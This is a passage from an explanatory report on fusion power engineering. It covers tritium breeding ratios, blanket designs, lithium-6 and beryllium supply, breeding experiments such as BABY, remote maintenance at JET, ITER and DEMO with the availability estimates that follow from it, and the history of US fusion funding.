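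A low burn efficiency raises the required ratio because the plant must double a larger start-up load and leaks more tritium. At 2 percent efficiency, it injects 50 times as much tritium as it burns. The Meschini model assumes that each component loses a ten-thousandth of the tritium that passes through it, so a component that handles the full flow loses half a percent of the amount burned. A few such components add about 0.02 to the required ratio. Meschini and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on this assumed leak rate.

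The required TBR can become impossible to reach when burn efficiency is very low. A demonstration plant that got only a quarter of its injected tritium into the plasma core and burned 0.36 percent of that would need a TBR of 1.82, while the best blankets might reach 1.1 to 1.2. Meschini and colleagues think this calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that tritium that misses the core goes straight to the pumps. In practice, the tritium drifts between the edge and the core many times before it is pumped out.

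The ratio of helium to unburned tritium in the exhaust gives the burn efficiency, because each fusion makes one helium nucleus and, in steady operation, the pumps remove helium as fast as the plasma makes it. If helium is only a tenth as concentrated in the exhaust region as in the core, the efficiency is about 1 percent. Experiments on existing tokamaks have measured helium concentrations in the exhaust region of half the core level or more, which would give 5 to 10 percent. Operators could raise the efficiency further by leaving more helium in the plasma, but helium displaces fuel. When the helium density in the core is 5 percent of the electron density, fusion power is 19 percent lower than it would be without helium.

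Processing time matters most when burn efficiency is low. Above 4 percent, the model plant can take longer than four hours to process its exhaust and still keep the required ratio below 1.1. Sending 90 percent of the exhaust straight back to the fuelling system cuts the required ratio by a tenth at 0.5 percent burn efficiency, but by only about 1 percent at 5 percent efficiency.

Inefficient extraction of tritium from the blanket barely raises the required breeding ratio. If the extractor catches 40 percent of the tritium on each pass instead of 95 percent, tritium builds up in the salt until the extractor removes it as fast as the blanket makes it. At 1 percent burn efficiency, the required ratio rises from 1.15 to 1.16. However, more tritium stays in the pipes, which makes maintenance and licensing harder.

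Meschini and colleagues combined these factors for a plant like ARC with 525 megawatts of fusion power. Their baseline has 70 percent availability, 2 percent burn efficiency, four-hour processing and direct recycling of 30 percent of the exhaust. Their improved fuel cycle has 90 percent availability, one-hour processing and 70 percent direct recycling. Their improved plasma has 10 percent burn efficiency.

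| Scenario | Required TBR, doubling in 1 year | Required TBR, doubling in 2 years | Start-up load (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.113 | 1.067 | 1.14 |
| Better fuel cycle | 1.064 | 1.039 | 1.12 |
| Better plasma | 1.029 | 1.017 | 0.33 |
| Both | 1.022 | 1.012 | 0.30 |

The required tritium breeding ratio ranges from 1.012 to 1.113, and improving the plasma lowers it more than improving the fuel cycle does. Meschini and colleagues consider a ratio below 1.1 very possible to achieve, 1.1 to 1.2 challenging but reasonable, and above 1.3 highly unlikely.

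Whether ARC can reach even the baseline depends on its vessel material. In the cited studies, the achievable breeding ratio is 1.053 with a vessel of Inconel, a nickel alloy, and up to 1.2 with a vanadium alloy. An Inconel vessel would fall short of the baseline even with a two-year doubling time.

The same group later accounted for tritium trapping, which they had left out. Neutrons create defects in the wall that trap tritium, and this tritium leaves the plant when workers replace the part. In *Impact of trapping on tritium self-sufficiency and tritium inventories*, Meschini, Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues (2025) calculated that the vessel would hold about 440 grams of trapped tritium. If workers replace the vessel, first wall and divertor every two years, the breeding ratio required for a two-year doubling time rises from 1.07 to 1.10. If the blanket stays at 1.07, doubling takes three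 years. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had no data on traps in irradiated vessel alloys and used data for tungsten instead.

Baking the old parts would recover some of their tritium, but a tungsten tile two centimetres thick would still retain a fifth of it after being heated to about 2,100 kelvin. Running the walls hotter helps more, because hot traps release tritium more easily. The team also notes that recent claims of achievable breeding ratios between 1.15 and 1.20 come from highly optimised, simplified models.

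Designs that need little tritium to start can quickly breed enough to start a second plant. *MANTA* (2024), a proposal for an American pilot plant, predicts a TBR of 1.15 and a start-up load of 440 grams. Even with a more cautious TBR of 1.10, its simulated fuel cycle produces enough tritium to start another such plant every six months. Its designers acknowledge that nobody has yet developed or tested a complete tritium fuel cycle for a tokamak.

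### Four kinds of blanket

| Blanket | Source of extra neutrons | How well it holds tritium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid ceramic | beryllium pebbles | releases it slowly from hot pebbles | Infinity Two |
| Lead-lithium | the lead | very loosely | Europe's water-cooled design |
| Molten salt (FLiBe) | beryllium in the salt | loosely | ARC |
| Liquid lithium | lithium-7 reaction only | very tightly | one version of STEP, a British design |

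A solid blanket contains pebbles of a lithium ceramic, usually a silicate or titanate, in steel boxes with beryllium. Tritium diffuses out of the hot pebbles, and a slow stream of helium carries it away. The ceramic does not burn, barely corrodes the steel, and stays in place in a magnetic field. But the boxes and cooling channels absorb neutrons, the pebbles can crack, and the beryllium swells and traps tritium. Engineers cannot top up the lithium without replacing the box.

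Lead-lithium is a liquid metal, about five-sixths lead by number of atoms, that serves as both multiplier and breeder. It can be pumped to an extraction plant outside the machine. Tritium leaves the metal easily, which helps extraction but also lets tritium escape through hot steel pipes into the coolant. Because the metal conducts electricity, its flow across the tokamak's magnetic field creates currents that slow it and make it much harder to pump. Europe's design reduces the problem by moving the metal slowly and removing the heat with water. Lead-lithium also corrodes steel, more quickly as it gets hotter.

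FLiBe, the salt in ARC, is a mixture of two parts lithium fluoride to one part beryllium fluoride. It conducts electricity poorly, so the magnetic field hardly slows it, and it can carry away both heat and tritium. The main tank contains little steel, and neutrons cannot make a liquid brittle. But when a neutron splits a lithium atom in the salt, it frees a fluorine atom that can combine with tritium to form tritium fluoride. This corrodes metal, so operators have to control the salt's chemistry. Researchers also know little about how FLiBe releases tritium, and published values for how fast tritium moves through it differ by several orders of magnitude.

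One STEP concept seals FLiBe inside porous ceramic pebbles, and nitrogen flowing between them removes heat and tritium. Meschini and colleagues estimate that tritium would take about six hours to diffuse out of a pebble. A metal cage keeps the pebbles apart, which makes this version more complex than an open tank.

Liquid lithium has far more lithium atoms per litre than FLiBe or lead-lithium, and fast neutrons can breed tritium from its lithium-7. It conducts heat well. It also holds tritium so tightly that little leaks out, but this makes the tritium hard to extract. Liquid lithium burns in air, reacts violently with water, and suffers from the same magnetic braking as lead-lithium.

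No blanket is best in every respect. FLiBe has the simplest structure, while solid ceramic avoids magnetic braking and most corrosion. The choice also depends on the wall material, because vanadium alloys work well with liquid lithium and steel limits how hot lead-lithium can run.

### Lithium-6 and beryllium

ARC's designers specified lithium with 90 percent lithium-6 to catch as many slow neutrons as possible. According to *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues, 2024), a plant like ARC needs about 250,000 litres of FLiBe. A litre weighs about two kilograms, so the blanket weighs about 500 tonnes and contains roughly 56 tonnes of lithium-6 and 46 tonnes of beryllium.

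The plant would consume very little of the lithium-6 in its blanket. Breeding each tritium atom uses up one lithium-6 atom, which weighs about twice as much, so a plant that burns 29 kilograms of tritium in a full-power year uses about 60 kilograms of lithium-6. The blanket would hold enough for centuries, so the main difficulty is obtaining the lithium-6 for the first fill.

Ore supply is not an obstacle either, since the first fill requires at least 850 tonnes of natural lithium, well under one percent of annual world production. The capacity to separate out the lithium-6 is missing. Until 1963, the United States separated lithium isotopes for hydrogen bombs at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, using a process that released hundreds of tonnes of mercury into the surroundings. Cleaner methods exist in laboratories, but nobody runs one at the scale of tens of tonnes a year. Because lithium-6 is a bomb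 material, governments would also control who could make and export it.

Beryllium supply is closer to being limited by mining. The world's mines produce roughly 300 tonnes a year, so one ARC-sized plant would need about two months of world output, and building ten a year would take more than the mines now produce. The salt can be reused, but only after a plant closes. Lead-lithium avoids the problem because lead is abundant, but it usually needs highly enriched lithium.

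### What the experiments have measured

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the first direct measurements of tritium breeding in molten salt with fusion neutrons. In BABY, short for Build A Better Yield blanket, the team heated 190 grams of salt (100 millilitres) to 700 °C in a nickel-alloy crucible. Two commercial neutron generators beside the crucible fired deuterium ions at a target containing tritium. They used a mixture of lithium fluoride and lithium chloride instead of FLiBe to avoid toxic beryllium while learning to run the equipment.

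The generators produced about 3.35 × 10¹³ neutrons in 24 hours of irradiation, with an uncertainty of 9 percent. Helium carried the tritium from the salt's surface through vials of water, which caught any soluble tritium. A furnace then oxidised the rest so that more water could catch it. The team counted 21 becquerels, or about 12 billion tritium atoms. Each neutron from the generators corresponds to one tritium atom burned, so the TBR was 3.57 × 10⁻⁴, about 3,000 times too low for a power plant.

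The low ratio was expected because only about 2 percent of the neutrons hit the salt. But the simulation predicted a ratio of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, so roughly a quarter of the expected tritium was missing. The team suspected that it had escaped through the crucible wall, and a model with a leak of that size fitted the timing of the tritium's release.

Nearly all the tritium came out as hydrogen gas with one tritium atom per molecule, although the team had expected tritium fluoride. Hydrogen gas would corrode a plant's pipes less, but it leaks through hot metal more easily. The team had passed hydrogen over the salt beforehand, which may have favoured this result, and FLiBe may behave differently from the salt tested.

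BABY also mainly tested the breeding reaction that would matter less in a power plant. Its neutrons were so fast that lithium-7 produced at least ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. A power plant's blanket would contain mostly lithium-6 and would first slow the neutrons down.

MIT's next version used ten times as much salt, about 1.9 kilograms, with better neutron detectors. *BABY 1L* (Woller and Delaporte-Mathurin, 2025) reports that the breeding ratios from four irradiations agreed very well with simulations. The missing quarter in the first experiment therefore looks like a collection problem rather than an error in the nuclear data. A litre of salt still catches only a small share of the neutrons, so the ratio remained far below one.

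The planned next step is LIBRA, which would place a neutron generator inside about 500 litres of FLiBe and aim for a tritium breeding ratio of at least one. An ARC-like plant would hold about 500 times as much salt. In late 2026, *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe* (2026) still listed LIBRA as planned. Its priorities for future experiments include recording the salt's chemical state with every tritium measurement and measuring tritium production independently of tritium release. The second matters because a quarter of the tritium in BABY was missing.

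Britain has a larger programme. UKAEA is setting up the £220 million Lithium Breeding Tritium Innovation facility (LIBRTI) at Culham, with a 14 MeV neutron source from the American company SHINE Technologies. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026) reported in July that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, ARC's developer, was the first international company to join. The company will build the first test articles, and its chief science officer hopes they will demonstrate net tritium production.

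LIBRTI has no breeding ratio results yet. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its first power plant, in Virginia, to generate electricity in the early 2030s, which leaves little time to change the blanket if the tests go badly.

ITER will test breeding in a burning plasma, but only in small modules installed in openings in the wall. The modules will cover well under one percent of the wall, so the machine's overall breeding ratio will stay close to zero, and engineers will compare each module's output with its simulation. These tests are many years away, because ITER plans its first tritium fill for 2039. Teams have already exposed mock-ups of several designs, three with ceramic breeders and one with lead-lithium, to 14 MeV neutrons, but the flux stayed below 5 × 10⁸ neutrons per square centimetre per second, about a millionth of what a power plant's first wall would receive.

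Kyoto Fusioneering's UNITY devices test other parts of the system. UNITY-1, in Japan, circulates hot lead-lithium through a strong magnetic field to test how well it carries heat. UNITY-2, the fuel loop in Canada, will process tritium that comes from elsewhere. Neither has a source of fusion neutrons, so neither can measure a breeding ratio.

### The claim that self-sufficiency is impossible

The best-known attack on tritium breeding comes from Michael Dittmar, a particle physicist at ETH Zurich, who wrote in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) that a self-sustained tritium cycle is "absolutely impossible". He took most of his figures from Sawan and Abdou, who had calculated that a plant would need a TBR of at least 1.15, even if it burned more than 5 percent of its tritium, held less than five days' reserve and took more than four years to double its stock. The best simulated blankets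 reached 1.15, but tests on mock-ups had measured about 15 percent less tritium than simulations predicted, which would lower the best blankets to about 1.0.

Sawan and Abdou drew a milder conclusion from the same figures. They saw a small window for self-sufficiency and called for intensive research, although they described the gap between simulation and experiment as alarming.

Some of Dittmar's other arguments are weaker. He put burn efficiency in the JET tokamak at about one part in a million and expected much the same from ITER. That figure is the tritium burned in a few seconds divided by all the tritium used for the experiment. The usual projection for ITER is 0.36 percent, thousands of times higher. He also calculated that a plant starting with 27 kilograms of tritium would need eight years to reach full power, because it could burn only 18 kilograms in the first year. But a plant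 that breeds more tritium than it burns gets its tritium back within days, so it doesn't need to store a year's supply.

Later models have also lowered the required breeding ratio. The ARC baseline needs 1.067 to double its tritium stock in two years, partly because it keeps a much smaller reserve, enough to cover a one-day failure in a quarter of the fuel system. A plant that doesn't have to supply another plant needs even less, about 1.023 in the Infinity Two study. Dittmar could fairly reply that these models assume a fuel cycle nobody has built, and that a fusion industry could hardly grow if its plants bred no surplus.

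His strongest point is the 15 percent gap between simulations and mock-ups. If simulations overestimated ARC's breeding ratio of 1.08 by as much, the true ratio would be below 0.95. No improvement in the fuel cycle could make up for that, because a self-sufficient plant always needs a ratio above one. Simulation and measurement agreed closely for BABY's one-litre version, which counts against an error that large, but only for a simple container in which lithium-7 produced most of the tritium. Mock-ups with steel, coolant and beryllium are harder to simulate and closer to a real blanket.

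"Absolutely impossible" is therefore too strong, because the discrepancy was measured in only some mock-ups and may not hold for all blankets. LIBRA could test whether simulations of FLiBe remain accurate near a tritium breeding ratio of one. But LIBRA is a tank of salt around a neutron generator, with no divertor or heating ports, so even a ratio above one there would not guarantee the same in a tokamak.

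## Replacing radioactive components by remote handling

Neutrons wear out a blanket even if it breeds enough tritium, so operators of a fusion plant have to shut the plant down every year or two to replace the inner parts. Nobody can go inside, so robots have to cut the old parts free, carry them out and fit new ones. The time this takes limits how much electricity the plant can sell. Most practical experience with this work comes from JET, which stopped running in December 2023.

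### Why people stay outside

For most of JET's life its operators avoided tritium, because the neutrons would have made the machine too radioactive to rebuild by hand. They ran a series of deuterium-tritium experiments in late 1997. When robots started work early the next year, the dose rate inside was 4.5 millisieverts an hour (Rolfe, 1999, *Experiences from the First Ever Remote Handling Operations at JET*). At that rate a worker would have used up JET's annual allowance within an hour, and people had to stay out for about a year.

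Loving, Crofts and colleagues (2013), in *Pre-conceptual Design Assessment of DEMO Remote Maintenance*, calculated a dose rate of 2,300 grays an hour inside DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant, a week after shutdown. For gamma rays a gray is about the same as a sievert, so this is about 500,000 times the rate in JET, and a person would receive a fatal dose in about ten seconds. After a year the rate would still be 800 grays an hour.

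Radiation also ruins robots' electronics, cables and seals. Existing robot arms capable of delicate work can withstand less than two million grays. An arm working inside the vessel would reach that limit in about eight weeks at the 1,500 grays an hour that Loving and colleagues expect there after a month. The rate is about 80 grays an hour in the ports, the openings into the vessel, so the same arm could work there for nearly three years. The designers therefore keep the delicate robots in the ports as much as possible and send them inside only for short jobs, such as rescuing another robot.

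Tritium and dust are a hazard even where the gamma rays are weak. Pick (1999), in *The Remote Exchange of the JET Divertor*, reports that the carbon dust and flakes in JET held a lot of tritium and released it continuously. Some of the dust also contained toxic beryllium. The operators kept the vessel slightly below atmospheric pressure so that air leaked inward, and they could send the extracted air through a plant that removed the tritium. After later tritium experiments, they cleaned the walls first. *Tritium removal from JET-ILW after T and D-T experimental campaigns* (2023) reports that this recovered 0.67 grams of tritium, about 58 percent by baking the vessel and most of the rest by running cleaning discharges.

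Radioactive decay would also keep the parts of a power plant hot. Loving and colleagues expect DEMO's spent blankets to need active cooling for up to 18 months before they settle at about 50 °C.

### What JET's robots have replaced

JET's main robot, Mascot, has two arms and rides on the end of a ten-metre jointed boom that enters through a port. An operator in a control room moves a matching pair of arms, and Mascot copies each movement. When Mascot touches something, motors push back on the operator's hands. Operators take about three months to learn this, partly by playing with Jenga blocks, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

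In 1998 the robots replaced the whole divertor in a 15-week shutdown, removing 144 modules and installing 192 new ones. Equipment faults took up less than three days. The robots loosened hundreds of bolts (480 by Rolfe's count, about 1,500 by Pick's), and none of those on the modules seized. Ten unplanned jobs came up. In one, a bent microwave guide trapped a module, and the team spent three days making levers and an inspection probe to free it. In another, the operators had to clean two windows 1.75 metres below the divertor by passing a long vacuum nozzle through a slot 12 millimetres wide.

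Rolfe found that many of the robots' times were comparable to those of people working by hand, especially for parts designed for robots. The robots fitted 0.55 modules an hour. In 1996, each team of people had fitted similar modules at 0.38 an hour, though two teams usually worked at once. The robots were slower with inner-wall tiles, handling 2.1 an hour compared with five for one team of people.

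The second big job was to replace JET's carbon wall with the beryllium and tungsten then planned for ITER. The work began in October 2009 and involved more than 7,000 components. The engineers added a second long boom that brought drawers of tools and tiles to Mascot, which saved about 20 minutes on each trip. *Design for High Productivity Remote Handling* (Sykes, Collins and colleagues, 2010) reports that the average time to remove an inner-wall tile fell by almost 60 percent compared with 1998.

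The job still overran. Once the old wall was out, a survey found about 100 places where the vessel differed from the computer model used to plan the work. Some parts that people had fitted by hand in earlier years sat about two millimetres from where the model put them, and many of the gaps between the new tiles had to be smaller than that. Workers had to modify tiles to fit, under strict rules for anything contaminated with beryllium or tritium. Matthews, Beurskens and colleagues (2011), in *JET ITER-Like Wall*, count several hundred such anomalies and say that they added four months to a twelve-month target. People also had to enter the vessel briefly three times for tasks that the robots could not do, and people could not do this in a power plant.

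*Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?* (2018), an analysis of video from JET, found that reducing the variation in task times could in theory save up to 41 percent of the time. Operators spent more than half of their time on recurring movements such as approaching the work and backing away from it.

### Cassettes, segments and whole vessels

ITER's divertor consists of 54 cassettes of about ten tonnes each, and its robots must place them to within half a millimetre, according to VTT, the Finnish research centre that helped develop the system. Fusion for Energy's *Mapping 10 000 tasks for ITER Divertor Remote Handling* estimates that replacing all of them will take six months and involve 10,000 tasks and 4,000 different functions. ITER expects to do this at least once in the machine's life.

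The blanket comes apart in smaller pieces, because a separate robot can take the front panels off the shield blocks behind them. ITER's *Design Requirements and Guidelines Level 2*, from the 2001 design, allowed three months to change one ring of blanket modules and provisionally eight weeks to replace six single modules.

Engineers at VTT rehearsed the cassette exchange for years on a full-scale mock-up. ITER's first remote-handling equipment to be ready for use on site, which moves the large plugs that close the ports, passed its factory tests in May 2026, according to Teleborsa's *Ansaldo Nucleare completa i test del sistema di movimentazione per ITER* (2026). None of ITER's robots will work on a machine activated by tritium fuel before 2039.

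DEMO's designers ruled out ITER's panel-by-panel method because of the dose rates. Robots would instead lift the blanket out through 16 ports in the top of the machine in 80 tall segments, shaped like slices of peel, and remove 48 divertor cassettes through ports at the bottom. Together these parts weigh about 3,500 tonnes, an average of 27 tonnes each. The heaviest part in JET's new wall weighed 130 kilograms, so JET's record provides little evidence about lifting at this scale, though it provides more about bolting, inspection and recovery from surprises.

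The original ARC design goes further and replaces the whole vacuum vessel in one piece. Its magnet coils come apart at joints, so a crane could lift off their upper halves and raise the vessel out of the drained salt tank. The new vessel could arrive fully assembled and tested. This replaces thousands of operations inside a radioactive vessel with a few heavy lifts. But the joints have some electrical resistance, and at the 1.5 percent cooler efficiency that Cohen and colleagues assumed for Yinsen, removing each kilowatt of heat from cold joints takes about 67 kilowatts of electricity. The crew would probably also have to warm the magnets and cool them again at every exchange. Nobody has exchanged a tokamak's vessel this way, so the method's main advantage, speed, is still a prediction.

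### Cutting and rejoining the pipes

Lifting a blanket segment out takes less time than the work before and after it. To reach the five segments below one of DEMO's upper ports, a crane first has to remove a shield plug. A robot then cuts the cooling and tritium pipes close to the segments and takes away the elbows, and a second machine removes the port's cover with the remaining pipe sections attached. Below, another robot takes out the three divertor cassettes so that a separate machine can enter through the divertor port and unfasten the segments from the vessel. After the segments are lifted out, the crew does everything in reverse, and also has to line up, weld and inspect every pipe.

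Loving and colleagues found that opening and closing the ports takes about three quarters of the total time. They assumed that 2 percent of the welds fail inspection. Even if each segment had only two pipes with two welds each, a port would have 20 welds and the whole plant 320. About six would fail, and a third of the ports would have at least one bad weld. The number of pipes depends on the blanket design and could well be higher. A failed weld means replacing the whole group of pipes that contains it.

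JET offers little evidence about pipe welding by robots because its wall tiles have no cooling pipes of their own. For ITER, engineers at RACE, a British robotics centre, have rehearsed replacing a test blanket module on a mock-up. ITER's *Test blanket modules* mentions a study of whether robots can cut and weld the cooling pipes of some first-wall parts. Fast, reliable pipe welding by robots looks like the largest untested assumption in DEMO's schedule. Engineers could test most of it now on unirradiated mock-ups, without a fusion plasma.

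### How much of the time a plant can run

In *Maintenance Duration Estimate for a DEMO Fusion Power Plant*, Crofts and Harman (2014) estimated how long it would take to replace every blanket segment and cassette by adding up the time for each operation, using JET's records where they could. With four sets of robots working in parallel, the job takes about 1,700 hours if nothing goes wrong. They added 520 hours for equipment failures, then allowed for robots working 16 hours a day and operators reaching 77 percent of the ideal pace, which brought the total to 4,300 hours, or about six months. A single set would need 22 months, and eight sets would need a little over three.

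To see what six months means for a plant, take a wall load of 2 megawatts per square metre. Steel receives about 12 dpa for each megawatt-year per square metre, so the wall collects 24 dpa in a full-power year, or 2 dpa a month. Availability, the share of the time that the plant can run, is then

availability = running time ÷ (running time + replacement time).

A first blanket with a limit of 20 dpa lasts 10 months, so if replacing it takes six months, the plant can run at most about 62 percent of the time (10 ÷ 16). A blanket with a limit of 50 dpa lasts 25 months, which raises the maximum to about 81 percent (25 ÷ 31). The actual figures would be lower because the six months cover only the robots' work. Crofts and Harman also allow a month for the machine to cool before the robots start and a month to pump out the vessel and condition it afterwards.

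| Blanket limit | Running time | Availability, robots' work only (6 months) | With cooling and pump-down (8 months) | With a single set of robots (24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 10 months | 62% | 56% | 29% |
| 50 dpa | 25 months | 81% | 76% | 51% |

A European study from 2005 put the minimum availability for a commercial plant at 75 percent. If each replacement took eight months, the plant would have to run for 24 months between replacements, and its steel would take 48 dpa at this wall load. With steel that lasts only 20 dpa, the plant could reach 75 percent only if the whole stop, including cooling and pump-down, took at most 3.3 months. An exchange of the whole vessel would have to be about that fast.

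Crofts and Harman's own figure is 77 percent, but it is for a blanket that stays in the machine through two 24-month runs. At 2 dpa a month, that blanket would accumulate 96 dpa, about twice what Europe's planners now expect even from the second set of blankets. At 12 dpa a year, the European review's rate for a smaller plant, it would accumulate 48 dpa. The 77 percent figure is therefore reasonable for a plant with a modest wall load and optimistic for a more powerful one.

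Designers could lower the wall load to make the blanket last longer. At 1 megawatt per square metre, a 20 dpa blanket runs for 20 months and availability rises from 56 to 71 percent. But the plant then produces about a third less energy per square metre of wall over time, so it would need a larger and more expensive machine for the same output. Better steel would avoid this trade-off. According to Fundación Bankinter, Hesch says engineers are trying to extend the time between replacements from one year to five. At 2 megawatts per square metre, five years of operation would expose the steel to 120 dpa, and availability would be 88 percent with eight-month stops.

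### Failures nobody planned

So far the arithmetic assumes that nothing breaks while the plant is running. Engineers describe breakdowns with two averages, the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair. For one failed blanket segment Crofts and Harman estimate about a month of robot work, and the cooling and pump-down bring the total to three months. With *F* as the mean running time between failures, and all times in months,

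availability = 1 ÷ (1 + planned stop ÷ running time + repair time ÷ *F*).

The repair time is an estimate, but the values of *F* below are assumptions, because no one has run a blanket long enough to measure how often it fails.

| Mean running time between failures | Availability, 20 dpa blanket | Availability, 50 dpa blanket |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 56% | 76% |
| 24 months | 52% | 69% |
| 12 months | 49% | 64% |
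| 6 months | 43% | 55% |

Limiting failures to one a year would require very reliable segments. With 80 in the machine, each would have to average 80 years between failures, so only about one in 40 could fail during 25 months of service. That leaves no allowance for faults in the divertor, magnets, heating systems or pumps. In the 20 dpa case, one segment failure a year would push availability below 50 percent, the level at which Abdou and colleagues become reasonably confident that a plant can breed its own tritium.

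The length of each repair matters as much as the number of failures. A small leak in one segment takes almost as long to fix as a broken segment, because operators have to cool the plant, open a port, and often remove neighbouring segments to reach it. Loving and colleagues assumed that nobody can repair a blanket in place. If robots could patch leaks from inside in a month, but cooling and pump-down took as long as before, the repair time would not change. Shorter cooling and pump-down would speed up every repair. It would also help if the blanket could run safely with a few leaking channels closed off.

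JET's 1998 shutdown is encouraging because the booms and Mascot were available at least 98 percent of the time, but DEMO's equipment would be much heavier than JET's and work under far more radiation. Crofts and Harman's allowance for equipment failures also depends heavily on the reliability they assumed, and they assumed that a spare machine is always ready to replace a broken one.

### Where the spent parts go

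Robots load each old part into a cask, a sealed transport container that docks with the port so that dust and tritium stay inside. ITER's casks will go to an on-site hot cell building for repair or disposal. DEMO's maintenance building would have a volume of 737,000 cubic metres, with 35 to 40 casks that together weigh about 11,000 tonnes. It would have room for one complete set each of used and new parts.

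That is barely enough for the first blankets. A 20 dpa blanket with an eight-month stop gives an 18-month cycle, which equals the longest cooling time Loving and colleagues expect, so the next load of hot parts could arrive just as the last one finished cooling. If the plant discarded everything it removed, it would produce about 47,000 tonnes of radioactive parts in 20 years, or about 25,000 tonnes with 50 dpa blankets.

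JET is now a first trial of handling such waste. UKAEA reported that Mascot entered the vessel in October 2024 for the first time in nearly a decade, after an upgrade of the whole remote-handling system that took more than 400,000 hours of work. The operators removed 66 tiles and other parts. About 3,700 more are due to be removed in the first phase of decommissioning, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Learning from JET decommissioning*, and the programme will last until at least 2040.

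Much of the early work concerns tritium. JET's tiles are intermediate-level waste when they leave the machine, but removing their tritium could make them low-level waste, which costs up to ten times less to dispose of. In trials at Culham, engineers heated whole tiles and components in a furnace, with different materials in the same load, and collected the released tritium as water. World Nuclear News' *Detritiation facility reopens at Culham* (2026) reported in August that the furnace was running again after a year of upgrades. The engineers are now cutting up treated parts to measure how much tritium remains.

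Heating removes tritium but not the radioactivity that neutrons induce. The method may work well for JET, whose parts were exposed to few fusion neutrons, but the steel in a DEMO blanket would be just as activated after heating. Heating would still make the steel safer to store, though its disposal class would depend on niobium, molybdenum and other impurities.

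## When these problems were known and why work was put off

Specialists wrote about tritium, wall damage and repairs decades before any fusion machine had these problems. In 1972 W. F. Vogelsang published a paper in Nuclear Technology on the breeding ratio, tritium inventory and doubling time of a deuterium-tritium reactor. Meschini and colleagues calculated the same quantities for ARC half a century later.

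Engineers also began to design complete power plants on paper in the early 1970s. The University of Wisconsin published one called NUWMAK in 1979, and Argonne National Laboratory followed with STARFIRE in 1980. Designing a whole plant means choosing a wall material, a breeder and a way to replace both, so these studies soon showed how much science and technology was missing. *Controlled Nuclear Fusion*, part of a US National Academies energy study from about 1980, recommended research on reactor materials and design as well as on plasmas. It said the programme had nearly shown that fusion was scientifically feasible.

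Lidsky (1983), a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT who had worked on fusion for about 20 years, described the problem to general readers in "The Trouble with Fusion", an essay in MIT's magazine Technology Review. He argued that neutrons damage the reactor and make it radioactive, and that the plasma needs a blanket, a shield and magnets around it, each up to a metre thick. With a plasma 2 to 3 metres in radius, the whole column would be about 5 metres in radius. He expected such a machine to be large, complex, expensive and unreliable, and concluded that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it."

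Lidsky wanted researchers to work on fuels that release few or no neutrons, such as a mix of hydrogen and boron. This proposal was the weakest part of his essay because, as he admitted, nobody knew how to ignite these fuels. Stacey's *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) put their power density at 50 to 100 times lower than that of deuterium-tritium fuel at the same plasma pressure.

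Stacey defended the programme against its critics but disputed little of Lidsky's diagnosis. He reduced the 5 metres to 3 or 4, thanks to better plasmas, and thought that new steels and vanadium alloys would need replacing only a few times in 40 years. He conceded that the question of complexity and reliability "remains today". He also wrote that resistance to neutron damage had been the main aim of fusion materials research for more than two decades, which dates the effort to the 1970s.

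By then the tritium problem had a thorough analysis too. Abdou, Vold and colleagues (1986) calculated the conditions for fuel self-sufficiency and found that the breeding margin did not cover the uncertainties. Errors in the nuclear data mattered less than how much about the plant was undecided. Some of those decisions, such as the choice of blanket, could be made without a burning plasma.

Kurtz, Ghoniem and colleagues (2010) told the committee that advises the US Department of Energy on fusion that materials research had much further to go than plasma physics to reach reactor conditions. They were all materials scientists, so one might discount this a little. But *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), organised by the plasma physics division of the American Physical Society, also says that materials and technology would "likely set the timescale" for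 a pilot plant.

### What the United States paid for

American spending on magnetic fusion rose from 32 million dollars in 1971 to 471 million in 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress. As spending grew, some of it went to materials. In 1976 planners listed two neutron sources alongside the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, the country's main plasma experiment, but only the weaker source ever ran.

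Spending then fell to about 341 million dollars in 1987, 28 percent below 1984 even before adjusting for inflation. During this decline, the Department of Energy cancelled FMIT, the accelerator planned for Hanford. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the competition for money to pressure on the federal budget and a weaker sense of urgency. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported the office's estimate that scientists would need another 30 years to find out whether fusion could fulfil its promise. The office thought this would take a substantial budget increase, or a moderate one with more help from Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

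No such increase followed. The 1994 budget was $344 million, according to the American Institute of Physics (1994). Confinement experiments received 49 percent of it, applied plasma physics 17 percent, and "development and technology" 23 percent. That last category had traditionally covered magnets and plasma heating as well as materials, so the share for walls, blankets and tritium was probably well below a quarter.

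In 1995 Congress appropriated 40 percent less for fusion than the Department of Energy had requested. It also told the department to emphasise plasma science and try more ways of confining a plasma, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The American Institute of Physics described this as a move from a "schedule-driven energy technology development program" to a science programme. The programme's mission still included fusion technology, but the department's next request was 256 million dollars, a quarter below the 1994 budget. Congress then pulled the United States out of ITER, though the country later rejoined.

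Western Europe and Japan gave the engineering more support than the United States did. *Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion*, an American study from about 1990, predicted that both would pass the United States by a substantial margin in fusion nuclear technology and materials before the mid-1990s. That prediction covered test facilities and industrial capability, so it gives little evidence of what share of their fusion budgets went to engineering. The study also predicted that the European and Japanese tokamaks would overtake the American one, which suggests that Europe and Japan were spending more on fusion overall.

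From 2020 to 2023, about 70 percent of the US fusion budget went to the country's two main tokamaks and ITER, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). All other work, including theory and tritium, shared the remaining 30 percent.

For a finer comparison, the table groups the budget lines (in millions of dollars) from the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

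| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning-plasma research and running the two tokamaks | 247 | 266 | 248 |
| ITER construction | 200 | 171 | 77.5 |
| Materials and internal components | 85 | 76 | 68 |
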